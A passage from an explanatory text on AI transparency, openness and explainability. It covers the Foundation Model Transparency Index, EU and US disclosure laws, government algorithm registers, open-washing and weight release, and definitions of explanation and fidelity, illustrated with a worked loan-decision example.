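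The remaining six points are harder to interpret because the indicators changed between 2024 and 2025. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team rewrote, split or merged the others, often making them stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities in terms as vague as "text generation", whereas in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Nobody has scored the 2024 disclosures against the 2025 indicators, so the effect of the stricter indicators is unknown.

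According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers wrote. Companies can disclose information that outsiders could not have found, but those that wrote their own reports also did somewhat better on six indicators for which the evidence is always public. Mistral's 37-point fall is especially hard to interpret because the company wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its main model changed from one that anyone could download to one that the public cannot.

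Still, some companies did become more secretive, in ways that stricter questions can't explain. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4, and it disclosed the type of chip it used but not how many.

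The 2025 edition of the Index is still the latest, but two smaller studies from 2026 cover some of the same topics. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) applied the Index's criteria for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to 41 model releases. The average release met 8.9 of 24 requirements. Releases with only the weights met 5.2, and those with enough to reproduce the model met 16.1. *MÖVE* (2026), a German test of models for use in government, scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the AI Act's documentation rules. The average score was 26.9 out of 42, or 64%, and the highest was 38, for a Swiss model designed with the Act in mind. Developers look considerably more transparent on *MÖVE* than on the Index, mostly because the questions differ.

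### Legal duties to disclose

Several laws now require disclosures that used to be voluntary.

| Law | Who must disclose | What, and to whom | Start date | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Instructions for use, to deployers | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
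| AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and deployers of chatbots, generators and some other systems | Notice that AI is involved, to the people who meet it | 2 August 2026 | The same |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Documentation, to regulators and to companies that build on the model; a summary of training data, to the public | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | The same |
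| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Safety plans and a report on each new model, to the public; serious incidents, to the state | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Safety plans, to the public; serious incidents, to the state | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Article 13 of the AI Act will cover the bank's loan model because the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. The software company will have to give the bank instructions covering how accurate the model is, when it is likely to fail and how to interpret its output. Applicants have no right to these instructions, but under Article 26 the bank must tell them that it uses a high-risk system to help decide on their applications. This duty is separate from the right to an explanation of the decision.

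Article 13 was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The regulation dates from 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. Its preamble cites delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent site about the Act, gives the delay as 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for AI in regulated products, and notes that the Omnibus did not roll back any rules that already applied. The loan applicant will therefore go without these protections for another year or more.

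Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated images, audio, video and text in a way that other software can detect. Deployers must label deepfakes, meaning realistic fakes of real people, places or events. The EU's Digital Omnibus gave providers whose generators were already on the market a few extra months to add the marks.

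Article 53 applies to companies that provide foundation models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models. Most of the information it requires goes to regulators on request and to businesses that build on the models. The public gets only a summary of the training data. Wan and colleagues therefore conclude that the Act requires little public transparency from these companies, but expect the summaries to raise future scores on data. A voluntary code of practice encourages companies to consider publishing more. Its signatories scored about 11 points higher on the 2025 Index than other companies, but the code came out too late to have caused the difference.

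California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, which excludes much smaller systems such as banks' loan models. It mainly addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing such risks and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. They may do this in a system card, which AI laboratories already produce. They must report a serious safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

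Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish under SB 53, but they must describe what they removed and why. This makes embarrassing results harder to hide, though not impossible. The $1 million fine is small, at 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company subject to it, while the European maximum is at least 3%.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The main differences are that the New York act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

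The federal government has tried to stop states from making such rules. In an executive order signed in December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones, and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers have to comply with SB 53 unless an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling displaces it.

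### Public registers of government algorithms

Governments also use AI to make decisions about people, who usually can't choose a different provider. Some governments therefore publish registers of the AI systems they use.

The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in 2021, is a two-part form. Public bodies use the first part to explain in plain language what a tool does and why they use it, and the second to give specialists details of the data, the model, the role of human staff and the risks. In February 2024 the government made the standard compulsory for central departments, for tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them. This is a policy requirement, and no law or fine enforces it. By January 2025 the register held only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which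 criticised the slow progress.

The Dutch government opened its Algorithm Register in December 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring model. Ministries, municipalities and other public bodies can enter their algorithms, including simple ones without AI. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they used. They named 433, only 5% of which were in the register. This is better evidence than the British count, because the auditors could compare the register with a list of systems.

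A register with so many gaps can mislead. Someone who looks up a benefits agency and finds nothing may conclude that it uses no AI, when the agency may not have filled in the form. The systems an agency least wants to discuss are probably the most likely to be missing.

There is much less evidence on who reads the registers. Few people are likely to search one unless they already suspect that an algorithm affected them, and a link in the letter announcing a decision would probably reach more of them. Campaigners and journalists are more likely readers. In Britain, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, built its own register from sources such as freedom of information requests, which suggests that such readers exist and that the official register did not give them enough information.

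The AI Act will add a European database in which providers must register most high-risk systems for listed uses, and public authorities must register their use of them. Providers must also register systems that fall under a listed use but that they consider harmless enough to be exempt from the high-risk rules. The Omnibus reduced the information these providers must enter, although its preamble still calls their registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Registration will be enforceable through fines, unlike registration in the British and Dutch registers.

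## Openness: access to models, code and data

Transparency means giving people information about an AI system, while openness means giving them access to the system itself or parts of it. A company that publishes its loan model's error rates is being transparent. If it also lets anyone download, run and change the model, it is being open. Wan and colleagues make nearly the same distinction in the Transparency Index, where they define transparency as public access to information and openness as public access to at least a model's weights.

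In responsible research and innovation, the policy approach that preceded responsible AI, openness meant both free access to research papers and data and letting people outside the laboratory help decide what to research. Debates about open AI mostly concern access. Anyone can download an open model, but this gives them no say in what its developer builds next.

### Weights without information, and the reverse

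In December 2025 the French company Mistral released Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion weights. Anyone can download the weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use and modification. But Mistral has published no training code, no technical paper and no information about the training data, according to the entry *Mistral Large 3* in the European Open Source AI Index, a database run from Radboud University in the Netherlands. A bank could run this model on its own computers, adapt it to read loan applications and test it on thousands of invented ones, but it could not find out what data the model was trained on.

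Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, by contrast, does not release the weights of its main model, Palmyra X5, yet it came second in the 2025 Index with 72 points. It disclosed the computing power, energy and water used in training, and put the cost of building the model at $7–8 million. However, customers cannot run the model independently, and they lose access if Writer withdraws it.

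In the Index, the five companies whose main models anyone can download averaged 50 points, and the eight closed companies averaged 35. Most of that gap comes from IBM, which scored 95. Without IBM, the open companies averaged 39. The median score of all five was DeepSeek's 32, below the closed companies' median of 37. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which have far more influence on the field, averaged 30.

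Publishing a model's weights automatically reveals some facts about it. All five open developers earned at least 75% of the points for basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture (the arrangement of its layers), much of which a technician could work out from the downloaded files. Amazon, Google and OpenAI earned none of these points. The files contain much less information about the training data. On the five indicators for properties of the data, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned one point, for stating how much data they used.

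### The parts a developer can open

People need a model's weights and inference code (the program that runs the model) to use or adapt it. Training code shows how the developers processed the data and adjusted the weights, and others can use it to repeat the training if they have the data and enough computing power. With access to the training data, a novelist can search for her books, and a researcher can check whether the data included the test questions. Evaluation code and data let outsiders rerun the developer's tests instead of trusting the published scores.

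The licence determines what people may legally do with released models, code and data. Meta's licences for its Llama models, for example, require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

Developers seem to describe their work more readily than they release it. *MusGO* (2025) rated 16 music-generation models. Developers fully disclosed the training procedure for eleven of them but released the full source code for only eight. They released no source code for six, and did not release the weights for those six either.

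### Levels of release and classes of openness

Because an AI system has so many parts, including models, code and data, researchers have proposed several ways to grade its openness. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sorts these proposals by whether they treat openness as a gradient, a score or a yes-or-no question.

The best-known gradient comes from Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, and has six levels:

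- fully closed, where only the developer can use the model
- gradual or staged release, where the developer widens access in steps
- hosted access, usually through the developer's website
- cloud or API access, where customers' own programs send requests to the model
- downloadable access, where people can obtain at least the weights
- fully open, where they can obtain everything, including the training data

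Staged release is hard to place among these levels because it describes a timetable more than a level of access. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, starting with a small version, and by November anyone could download the largest one. The downloadable level also covers a very wide range of releases. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that people usually call the last two levels "open source", although the risks and benefits of a release depend on which parts it includes.

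*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) lists 17 components and sorts them into three classes. Each class includes everything in the one below it.

| Class | What it adds |
| --- | --- |
| III. Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report or research paper, evaluation results, model card, data card; sample outputs are optional |
| II. Open Tooling | Code for training, testing, running and evaluating the model; evaluation data; supporting software |
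| I. Open Science | Research paper, training datasets, code for preparing the data, weights from intermediate stages of training; further metadata are optional |

Even the lowest class requires a data card, which is a short description of the training data, so Mistral Large 3 would not qualify for it despite its permissive licence. Developers can also see from the classes what to release next, which they can't see from a score out of 100. However, a developer who published all the training data but no evaluation code would get no credit for the data. According to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), the OECD adopted this framework as its reference taxonomy in a 2025 guide to AI openness for policymakers.

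### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, treats openness in AI as a yes-or-no property. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, released in October 2024, requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes.

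People need certain materials to exercise these freedoms, so the developer must also provide the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information", which is a description of the data rather than the data themselves. The description must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. It must cover all the data, including any that the developer cannot share, and explain where they came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them. If others can obtain any of the data, even for a fee, the developer must say where.

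The Open Source AI Definition's lack of a data requirement caused an immediate dispute. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, published on the website of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a free-software charity, Kühn (2024) wrote that advocates had feared this moment for decades. FOSS Force (2025) reported that two prominent critics, Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, were still unpersuaded a year later. Critics also objected to applying the term "open source" to AI at all, and feared that a looser meaning would make the term useless for ordinary software.

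The Open Source Initiative's main argument against requiring developers to release their data is practical. Its *Explaining the concept of Data information* argues that anyone who distributes a large dataset internationally has to deal with privacy law, copyright, patents and trade secrets, and that the requirement would put open projects at a disadvantage against secretive ones. Elsewhere, the initiative says such a rule would confine open-source AI to a "tiny" niche. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (2026) supports part of this argument, finding that copyright restrictions and legal uncertainty hold back even publicly funded European projects that want to be open.

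The disagreement is about whether training data play the same role for a model as source code does for a program. The freedom to modify a model mostly doesn't depend on the original data, because people usually adapt a model by training the existing weights a little further on new examples. The data matter more for the freedom to study. If the software company described its loan data fully but kept the records private, as it would have to, a researcher would learn that the data left out refused applicants, but could not count the borrowers from a particular postal code or look for mistakes in their records. The critics therefore seem right that the definition weakens the freedom to study, although a stricter one would prevent any model trained on bank or hospital records from being open source.

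The dispute affects few of the best-known models, because most of them fail even the lenient test. Of the five open developers in the Transparency Index, only IBM released code that lets others train its model. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* noted when the definition came out that Llama also fails the data requirement. Llama's licence restricts use as well.

### Open-washing

Critics call it open-washing when a company markets a model as open while withholding most of its parts. The linguists Mark Dingemanse and Andreas Liesenfeld began tracking this in July 2023 and now run the database that includes the rating of Mistral Large 3. It covers 15 features of each model, grouped under availability, documentation and access. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) complain that Meta markets Llama as open source although it releases little except the weights, which they call "the most inscrutable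 component".

Their list of 27 August 2026 ranks about 120 models. The five most open are YuLan-Mini (from a Chinese university), Apertus (from Switzerland), BLOOMZ, OLMo and SmolLM. The company Hugging Face made SmolLM, and universities, research collaborations or non-profits made the other four. Models from large commercial developers rank much lower. DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT OSS are around the middle, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3 are in the bottom third, and Alibaba's Qwen is close to the end. Lumo, an assistant from the privacy company Proton, is last, and the researchers accused it of setting a record in open-washing.

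IBM's Granite ranks slightly below the middle of this list, although IBM came first by a wide margin in the Transparency Index. The two rankings cover different versions of Granite, which may explain some of the gap. They also measure different things, and a company can answer nearly every question about a model without releasing all the materials behind it.

Liesenfeld (2025) argues that partly open releases are actively harmful. On the day Mistral released its new models, he accused it of taking attention from smaller projects, such as Apertus, that also publish their data. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that such releases are harmful. It found that users of r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models on their own computers, judge openness by what they can do with a model. That mostly depends on having the weights, so a weights-only release benefits them.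 The complaint about calling these releases "open" still stands, because a user who wants to know what a model learned from needs more than the weights.

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued more broadly that even a fully open model does little to spread power, because a few companies control the computing resources, data and routes to customers needed to build a competitor. Their argument is more convincing for training large models from scratch than for a small firm that only wants to adapt one.

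### What the AI Act exempts

In Europe, the label "open source" can also reduce a company's legal duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models lists three duties that providers of open-source models can avoid: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to companies that build on the model, and, for providers outside the EU, appointing a representative there. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, license the model so that people can use, change and distribute it, and make it available free of charge. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that a licence fails this test if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Llama's licence has such a user threshold.

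The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained using more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of exempt models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. *Recital 104* states that an open licence "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about the data. This seems inconsistent with *Recital 102*, which treats models as highly transparent and open if their weights, architecture and usage information are public. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the summer 2026 amendments to the Act left the rules for general-purpose models in place.

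A separate provision, Article 2(12), exempts many open-source AI systems from the entire Act. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* describes this as recognition of open source's value for research and innovation. The exemption does not cover high-risk systems, so the software company could not avoid the rules on credit scoring by publishing its loan model as open source.

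The European Open Source AI Index warned that the Act did not define openness clearly, and that a company might claim exemption by putting an open licence on a single part of its system. The Commission's later guidelines narrowed this loophole by setting conditions for the licence and the published parts. However, an exempt company still only has to publish a summary of its data. A company in Mistral's position could qualify for the exemption if its model is below the systemic-risk threshold.

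### Whether to release the weights

Open weights make independent scrutiny easier. Researchers can run whatever tests they like, without the developer watching or closing their accounts, and they can examine the model's internal calculations. They can also repeat a study after the developer has retired the model from its own service. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* cautions that weights alone do not guarantee identical results, which may also depend on software, hardware and settings.

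Openness also affects how much power AI suppliers have. The European Commission's *Europe's Open-Source AI Landscape* reports that more than half of developers regularly use open models, datasets or tools, and argues that these help universities, public bodies and small firms use AI without depending on a proprietary supplier. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* accepts that companies need some secrecy to recover the high cost of training, but warns that a company controlling both a model and the products around it can shape standards and make customers more dependent.

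The main objection to releasing weights openly is that the developer cannot take them back. If a hosted model turns out to help people write malicious software, the developer can block those users or correct the model the same day. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do neither, and users can remove many of the safeguards with some further training. Researchers who favour "structured access" therefore want developers to offer powerful models only through interfaces that the developers can monitor and shut off. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* recommended against unrestricted release of the most capable systems and proposed staged or gated access instead. Such access can serve outside researchers well, but the developer usually decides who gets it. MAIAM would give that decision to regulators.

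People still disagree about whether releasing AI models openly is wise. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise", as quoted in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), but OpenAI itself released the GPT OSS weights in 2025. Whether a release is wise depends largely on how much more harm people could do with it than they already could with closed models and older tools. Releasing the four-weight loan formula would add almost no harm, while releasing a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws could add a great deal.

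The choice between open and closed models depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* notes that closed models often perform better or offer features that open ones lack, but that this could change within several years as the abilities of the largest models pass into smaller ones. If the gap is narrow, a bank gives up less by choosing an open model, but a company that withholds its weights to prevent misuse gives the world little extra time to prepare, unless the developers of open models hold back too.

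## Explainability: an explanation as an interface between people and a decision maker

When a model refuses someone a loan, the applicant needs an explanation. Even a person who has downloaded an open model, and so has all its weights, may be unable to give one.

### Where the definition comes from

Early AI programs could explain themselves by showing their rules. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, used rules written by experts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats its "Explanation system" as a forerunner of today's attempts to make AI explain its answers. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) describes the first explanations as traces of a program's reasoning, written as if the reader knew as much as the designer. A neural network has no written rules to show, so someone has to construct the explanation separately.

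In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) defined an explanation as an "interface" between people and a decision maker that is "both an accurate proxy of the decision maker and comprehensible to humans".

They wrote this in a paragraph about interpretability. Following the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, they had just defined it as the ability to explain something or give its meaning in understandable terms. A year later, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues drew on that same paragraph to define two supposedly different words, using the part about understandable terms for interpretability and the part about an interface for explainability. Unsurprisingly, researchers have often used the two words interchangeably, as *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports.

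*Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2024) uses "interface" in a more ordinary sense. Its "explainable interface" is the layer that presents explanations to users in a convenient form. For Guidotti and colleagues, the interface is the account itself, so a bank's false account would fail their definition even if it appeared on a well-designed screen.

### The parts of the definition

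Guidotti and colleagues formally treat the decision maker as a function that takes the facts of a case and returns a label. In the loan case, the network and the bank's 20% limit together produced the refusal, so from here on "black box" means both.

The proxy is a simpler stand-in for the black box, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. The definition requires an explanation to be both accurate and comprehensible because an account can easily meet one condition and fail the other. The network's full set of weights is perfectly accurate, but no applicant could understand it. An applicant could easily understand "We refuse people who are bad risks", but would learn nothing from it about how the network identifies those people.

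In the formal version by Guidotti and colleagues, the explanation describes the logic of the stand-in. It therefore describes the black box only to the extent that the stand-in behaves like it.

### Counting agreement

The usual measure of that likeness is fidelity, the share of cases in which the stand-in agrees with the black box:

fidelity = (cases in which both give the same answer) / (all cases)

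Guidotti and colleagues calculate fidelity the same way as accuracy, except that they compare the stand-in's answers with the black box's answers instead of with what really happened. A faithful stand-in therefore repeats the black box's mistakes. An explanation should do this, because the applicant wants to know why this system refused them, whether or not it was right.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and the black box refuses 100 of them. A stand-in with two rules refuses 90 people, including 60 of the 100 the black box refused.

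| | Stand-in refuses | Stand-in approves | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black box refuses | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Black box approves | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

The two agree on 60 refusals and 870 approvals, which gives a fidelity of 93%. But most people who want an explanation are among the 100 the bank refused, and for that group fidelity is only 60%. The other 40 would receive rules under which they should have got the loan.

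Nearly all of the 93% comes from the approvals. A stand-in that approved everybody would score 90% and explain no refusals. Guidotti and colleagues also mention the F1-score, which leaves out the cases that both approve. Here it is 2 × 60 / (100 + 90), or 63%, which is a much better guide to what the refused applicants would get. A bank that reports a single fidelity figure should therefore say whose cases it covers.

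### Why accuracy and comprehensibility conflict

The bank can reduce the 70 disagreements by adding rules. If many of the 40 unexplained refusals went to people with moderate debts who had recently changed jobs, a third rule could cover them. That rule would also catch some people whom the network approved because they had savings, so it would need an exception. Because the facts interact in the network, each further rule tends to cover fewer people and need more conditions. The bank could reach 100% fidelity on these 1,000 cases by writing a separate rule for every remaining disagreement, but the list would then be little more than a record of past decisions and might not help with the next applicant.

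Meanwhile the list becomes harder to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites the finding that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Researchers usually measure the difficulty of an explanation by its size, such as the number of rules or the depth of a tree. Guidotti and colleagues call this a rough approximation, and none of the work they surveyed had measured how long people need to understand an explanation.

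*Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) gives the compromise as a formula, taken from a popular method called LIME. Among the simple models g that could stand in for a black box f, the method picks the one with the lowest value of

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g matches f in the neighbourhood π of the case, and Ω measures how complex g is. The same idea works for the bank's rules. Let L be the percentage of disagreements, and let each rule add 0.5 to Ω. The two-rule list scores 7 + 1 = 8. A ten-rule list that disagrees in only 4% of cases scores 4 + 5 = 9, so the short list wins. If each rule adds only 0.1, the scores are 7.2 and 5, and the long list wins. The formula doesn't settle how much a rule should cost, which depends on who has to read the list.

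Better methods cannot remove this conflict entirely. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, a model that performs well in it, an explanation that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness of that explanation to the model's behaviour. Their inequality has this form, leaving out some small terms:

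(prediction error) + (length of a completely faithful explanation) ≥ (complexity of the task)

They measure the complexity of the task by the length of the shortest program that could produce the right output from the input, averaged over cases. If this average is large and the error is small, the explanation must be long. Nobody can take in an extremely long explanation, though a short one may also be unreadable.

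The theorem applies to complete accounts of what a model does. It does not rule out a short, exact account of one decision, or short accounts of models that do simple tasks.

### One decision or the whole model

Guidotti and colleagues call a model globally interpretable if people can follow its whole logic to every possible outcome. They use "local interpretability" for cases where people can understand only the reasons for a specific decision. The two-rule list is an attempt at a global explanation. A local explanation for our applicant might be that the missed payment pushed their estimated risk over the limit.

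A local explanation can be short because it only has to be right about one case and others close to it. For the same reason, it should not be applied to cases that are less similar. For example, if one applicant is refused a loan because of a missed payment, another applicant with a missed payment may still get the loan.

Local explanations can also hide a pattern across decisions. If a bank sent all 100 refused applicants accurate letters, each citing debts or missed payments, someone who read them one at a time would not discover that the bank refuses people from one district twice as often as everyone else. A regulator looking for discrimination needs a global explanation, which the applicant may have no use for.

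### Interpreting, comprehending and justifying

For Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, interpretability is the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer. They call it a passive characteristic that comes from the model's design, whereas explainability is active and covers whatever someone does to make a model clear. By this distinction, the four-weight loan formula is interpretable and the network is not, though the network may still be explainable if someone can give a good enough account of it. Miller (2017), however, treats the two words as equivalent in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*.

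Comprehension depends on the reader. Rosenfeld and Richardson point out that two users may take different explanations from the same output. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) adds that a faithful explanation misleads just as much as a false one if the reader misinterprets it. For example, an applicant who reads "years in present job" as "years in work" draws a false conclusion from an accurate explanation.

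Justifying a decision means arguing that it was right. Under Rosenfeld and Richardson's definition, a justification needs no connection to how the system reached the decision. The bank might tell the applicant that people with such high debts often default. This could be true, and a decent reason to refuse the loan, even if the network had relied mainly on the postal code. But the bank would then be giving a false explanation if it said that the debts were why the system refused the loan.

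### Adding the audience

The interface definition requires an account that "humans" can comprehend but does not specify which humans. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues considered this a serious gap because clarity depends on the audience. They revised the definition so that an explainable AI is one that, given an audience, "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand".

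This fills the gap but drops the explicit demand for accuracy. False details can make a system's functioning seem clear, even if one could argue that they never make it clear. It is safer to combine the two definitions and require an account that is accurate about the decision maker and understandable to its audience.

The four people in the loan case would need different ones:

- The applicant needs a local explanation in everyday language, such as "Without the payment you missed in March, we would have approved the loan."
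- The loan officer also needs a local explanation, plus a warning if the case is unlike those the network learned from.
- The bank's managers need a short global account with its fidelity. The two-rule list may be good enough for them, provided they know that it fails for 40% of refusals.
- The regulator can cope with a long global account. Two hundred rules are no use to the applicant, but a team of statisticians could work through them in a month.

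Guidotti and colleagues also consider how much time a person has to understand an explanation. Someone facing an imminent disaster needs a simple explanation, whereas a loan procedure allows time for a fuller one.

So it makes little sense to call a system explainable without naming the audience. The danger is that a bank could decide that applicants need very little explanation. The accuracy condition limits this danger, because the applicant's explanation may leave out most of the regulator's but must not contradict it.

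### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects explaining black boxes in this way because, she writes, "Explanations must be wrong." An explanation that matched the model completely would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. If explanations match the model 90% of the time, they are wrong 10% of the time, and a reader who can't tell which ones are wrong has no reason to trust any of them.

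This argument does not necessarily defeat the definition, which requires the proxy to be accurate, not perfect. The bank can also find out which explanations are wrong by running the proxy and the black box on the same application and comparing the results. It would then know not to send the two rules to the 40 people they don't fit, although it would still owe those people an explanation. Some statements about a single decision are also exactly true without reproducing the model. For example, anyone with access to the network can delete the missed payment, run the application again and see whether the answer changes.

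Rudin also makes an argument that is harder to answer, which is that a stand-in can produce the same outputs as a black box for different reasons. She describes a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a stand-in that uses race could reproduce many of the predictions and give the explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake with COMPAS, a secret commercial model that American courts use. Its journalists approximated COMPAS scores with a simple model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS also depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

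Fidelity can't detect this problem because it measures only whether the answers match. A rule based on postal codes might agree with the loan network in every case on file even though the network relied on debts and savings. Fidelity would be 100%, but a letter that gave the postal code as the reason for a refusal would be false. An explanation that gives reasons for a decision therefore has to be accurate about those reasons as well as the result.

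Rudin proposes calling such stand-ins "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The name suits the two-rule list, which reliably shows only which applicants the black box tends to refuse. For high-stakes decisions, she would use a model that people can interpret without a stand-in.

### What people want when they ask why

Tim Miller's objection draws on the social sciences. He reviewed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other and concluded that AI researchers mostly rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He uses the term "causal attribution" for a complete list of causes, such as the contribution of each of the 150 facts to the network's result. An explanation can be drawn from such a list, but most people could not do this themselves.

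According to Miller, explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, which he calls the foil, and they often leave the foil unsaid. The four-weight formula shows how much depends on it. It put our applicant, with 40% of income going to debts, one missed payment and two years in the job, at 27%. "Why did you refuse me?" could mean any of these:

| The question | The comparison | The answer |
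| --- | --- | --- |
| Why did you refuse me rather than approve me? | The same person with no missed payment: 17% | The missed payment |
| Why me and not my neighbour? | A neighbour with the same debts and missed payment, but ten years in the job: 14% | Years in the job |
| Why now and not last year? | The same person a year ago, with the missed payment already on record but debts at 25% of income: 18% | The increase in debts |

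All three answers are accurate, and each would be unhelpful as a reply to either of the other questions.

People also expect explanations to be selective, giving one or two causes rather than the full set. Even the question in the top row has more than one good answer, because lower debts would also have brought the applicant under the limit. Explanations are also social. They are part of a conversation in which the explainer considers what the other person already believes. Miller adds that causes satisfy people better than probabilities do, so a letter saying only that 27% exceeds 20% would probably disappoint the applicant.

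Most of this fits the interface definition, since it describes what makes an account comprehensible. But it counts against treating the stand-in as a finished explanation. A good stand-in is more like a source people can use to answer many different questions. Guidotti and colleagues seem to recognize this, since they remark that an explanation people can query is more usable than a fixed text.

Selection is more of a problem, because the explainer chooses which causes to mention. Miller observes that explanations can be used to persuade, and that someone who wants to win trust might prefer a convincing cause to a more likely one. The accuracy condition forbids the bank from inventing a cause, but it is less clear that it forbids the bank from always mentioning the missed payment and never the postal code. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* counts strategically narrowing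 an explanation as a failure of fidelity. That seems right, since otherwise a bank could mislead applicants using only true statements.

### Accurate accounts of bad reasons

An explanation can be accurate and clear and still give no good reason for the decision. Guidotti and colleagues describe a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used in the 1970s and 1980s to screen applicants. The program had no information on ethnicity, but it inferred ethnicity from surnames and places of birth and lowered the chances of applicants from ethnic minorities. Telling an applicant "The program marked you down because of your surname" would have been accurate and clear, but it would not have justified the decision.

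*On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence* (Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues, 2021) requires an explanation to be intelligible and acceptable to the person who receives it, but allows it to be independent of how the system reached its decision. A dishonest bank could therefore satisfy the definition with a respectable reason that had nothing to do with why it refused an applicant. The true explanation would fail because no applicant would accept it.

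Defining an explanation as an interface between people and a decision maker works better when a decision was made for a bad reason, because the definition doesn't require the reason to be acceptable. An accurate explanation of a bad reason is valuable because it exposes the reason. Someone with the authority to overturn the decision must then judge separately whether the reason was good enough.

### When a language model explains its own answer

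A bank might use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to assess applications, and then ask it why it refused one. Such a model can adapt its wording to each reader and answer follow-up questions, which provides much of what Miller found missing. But the model produces its explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation accurately describes what led to the decision.

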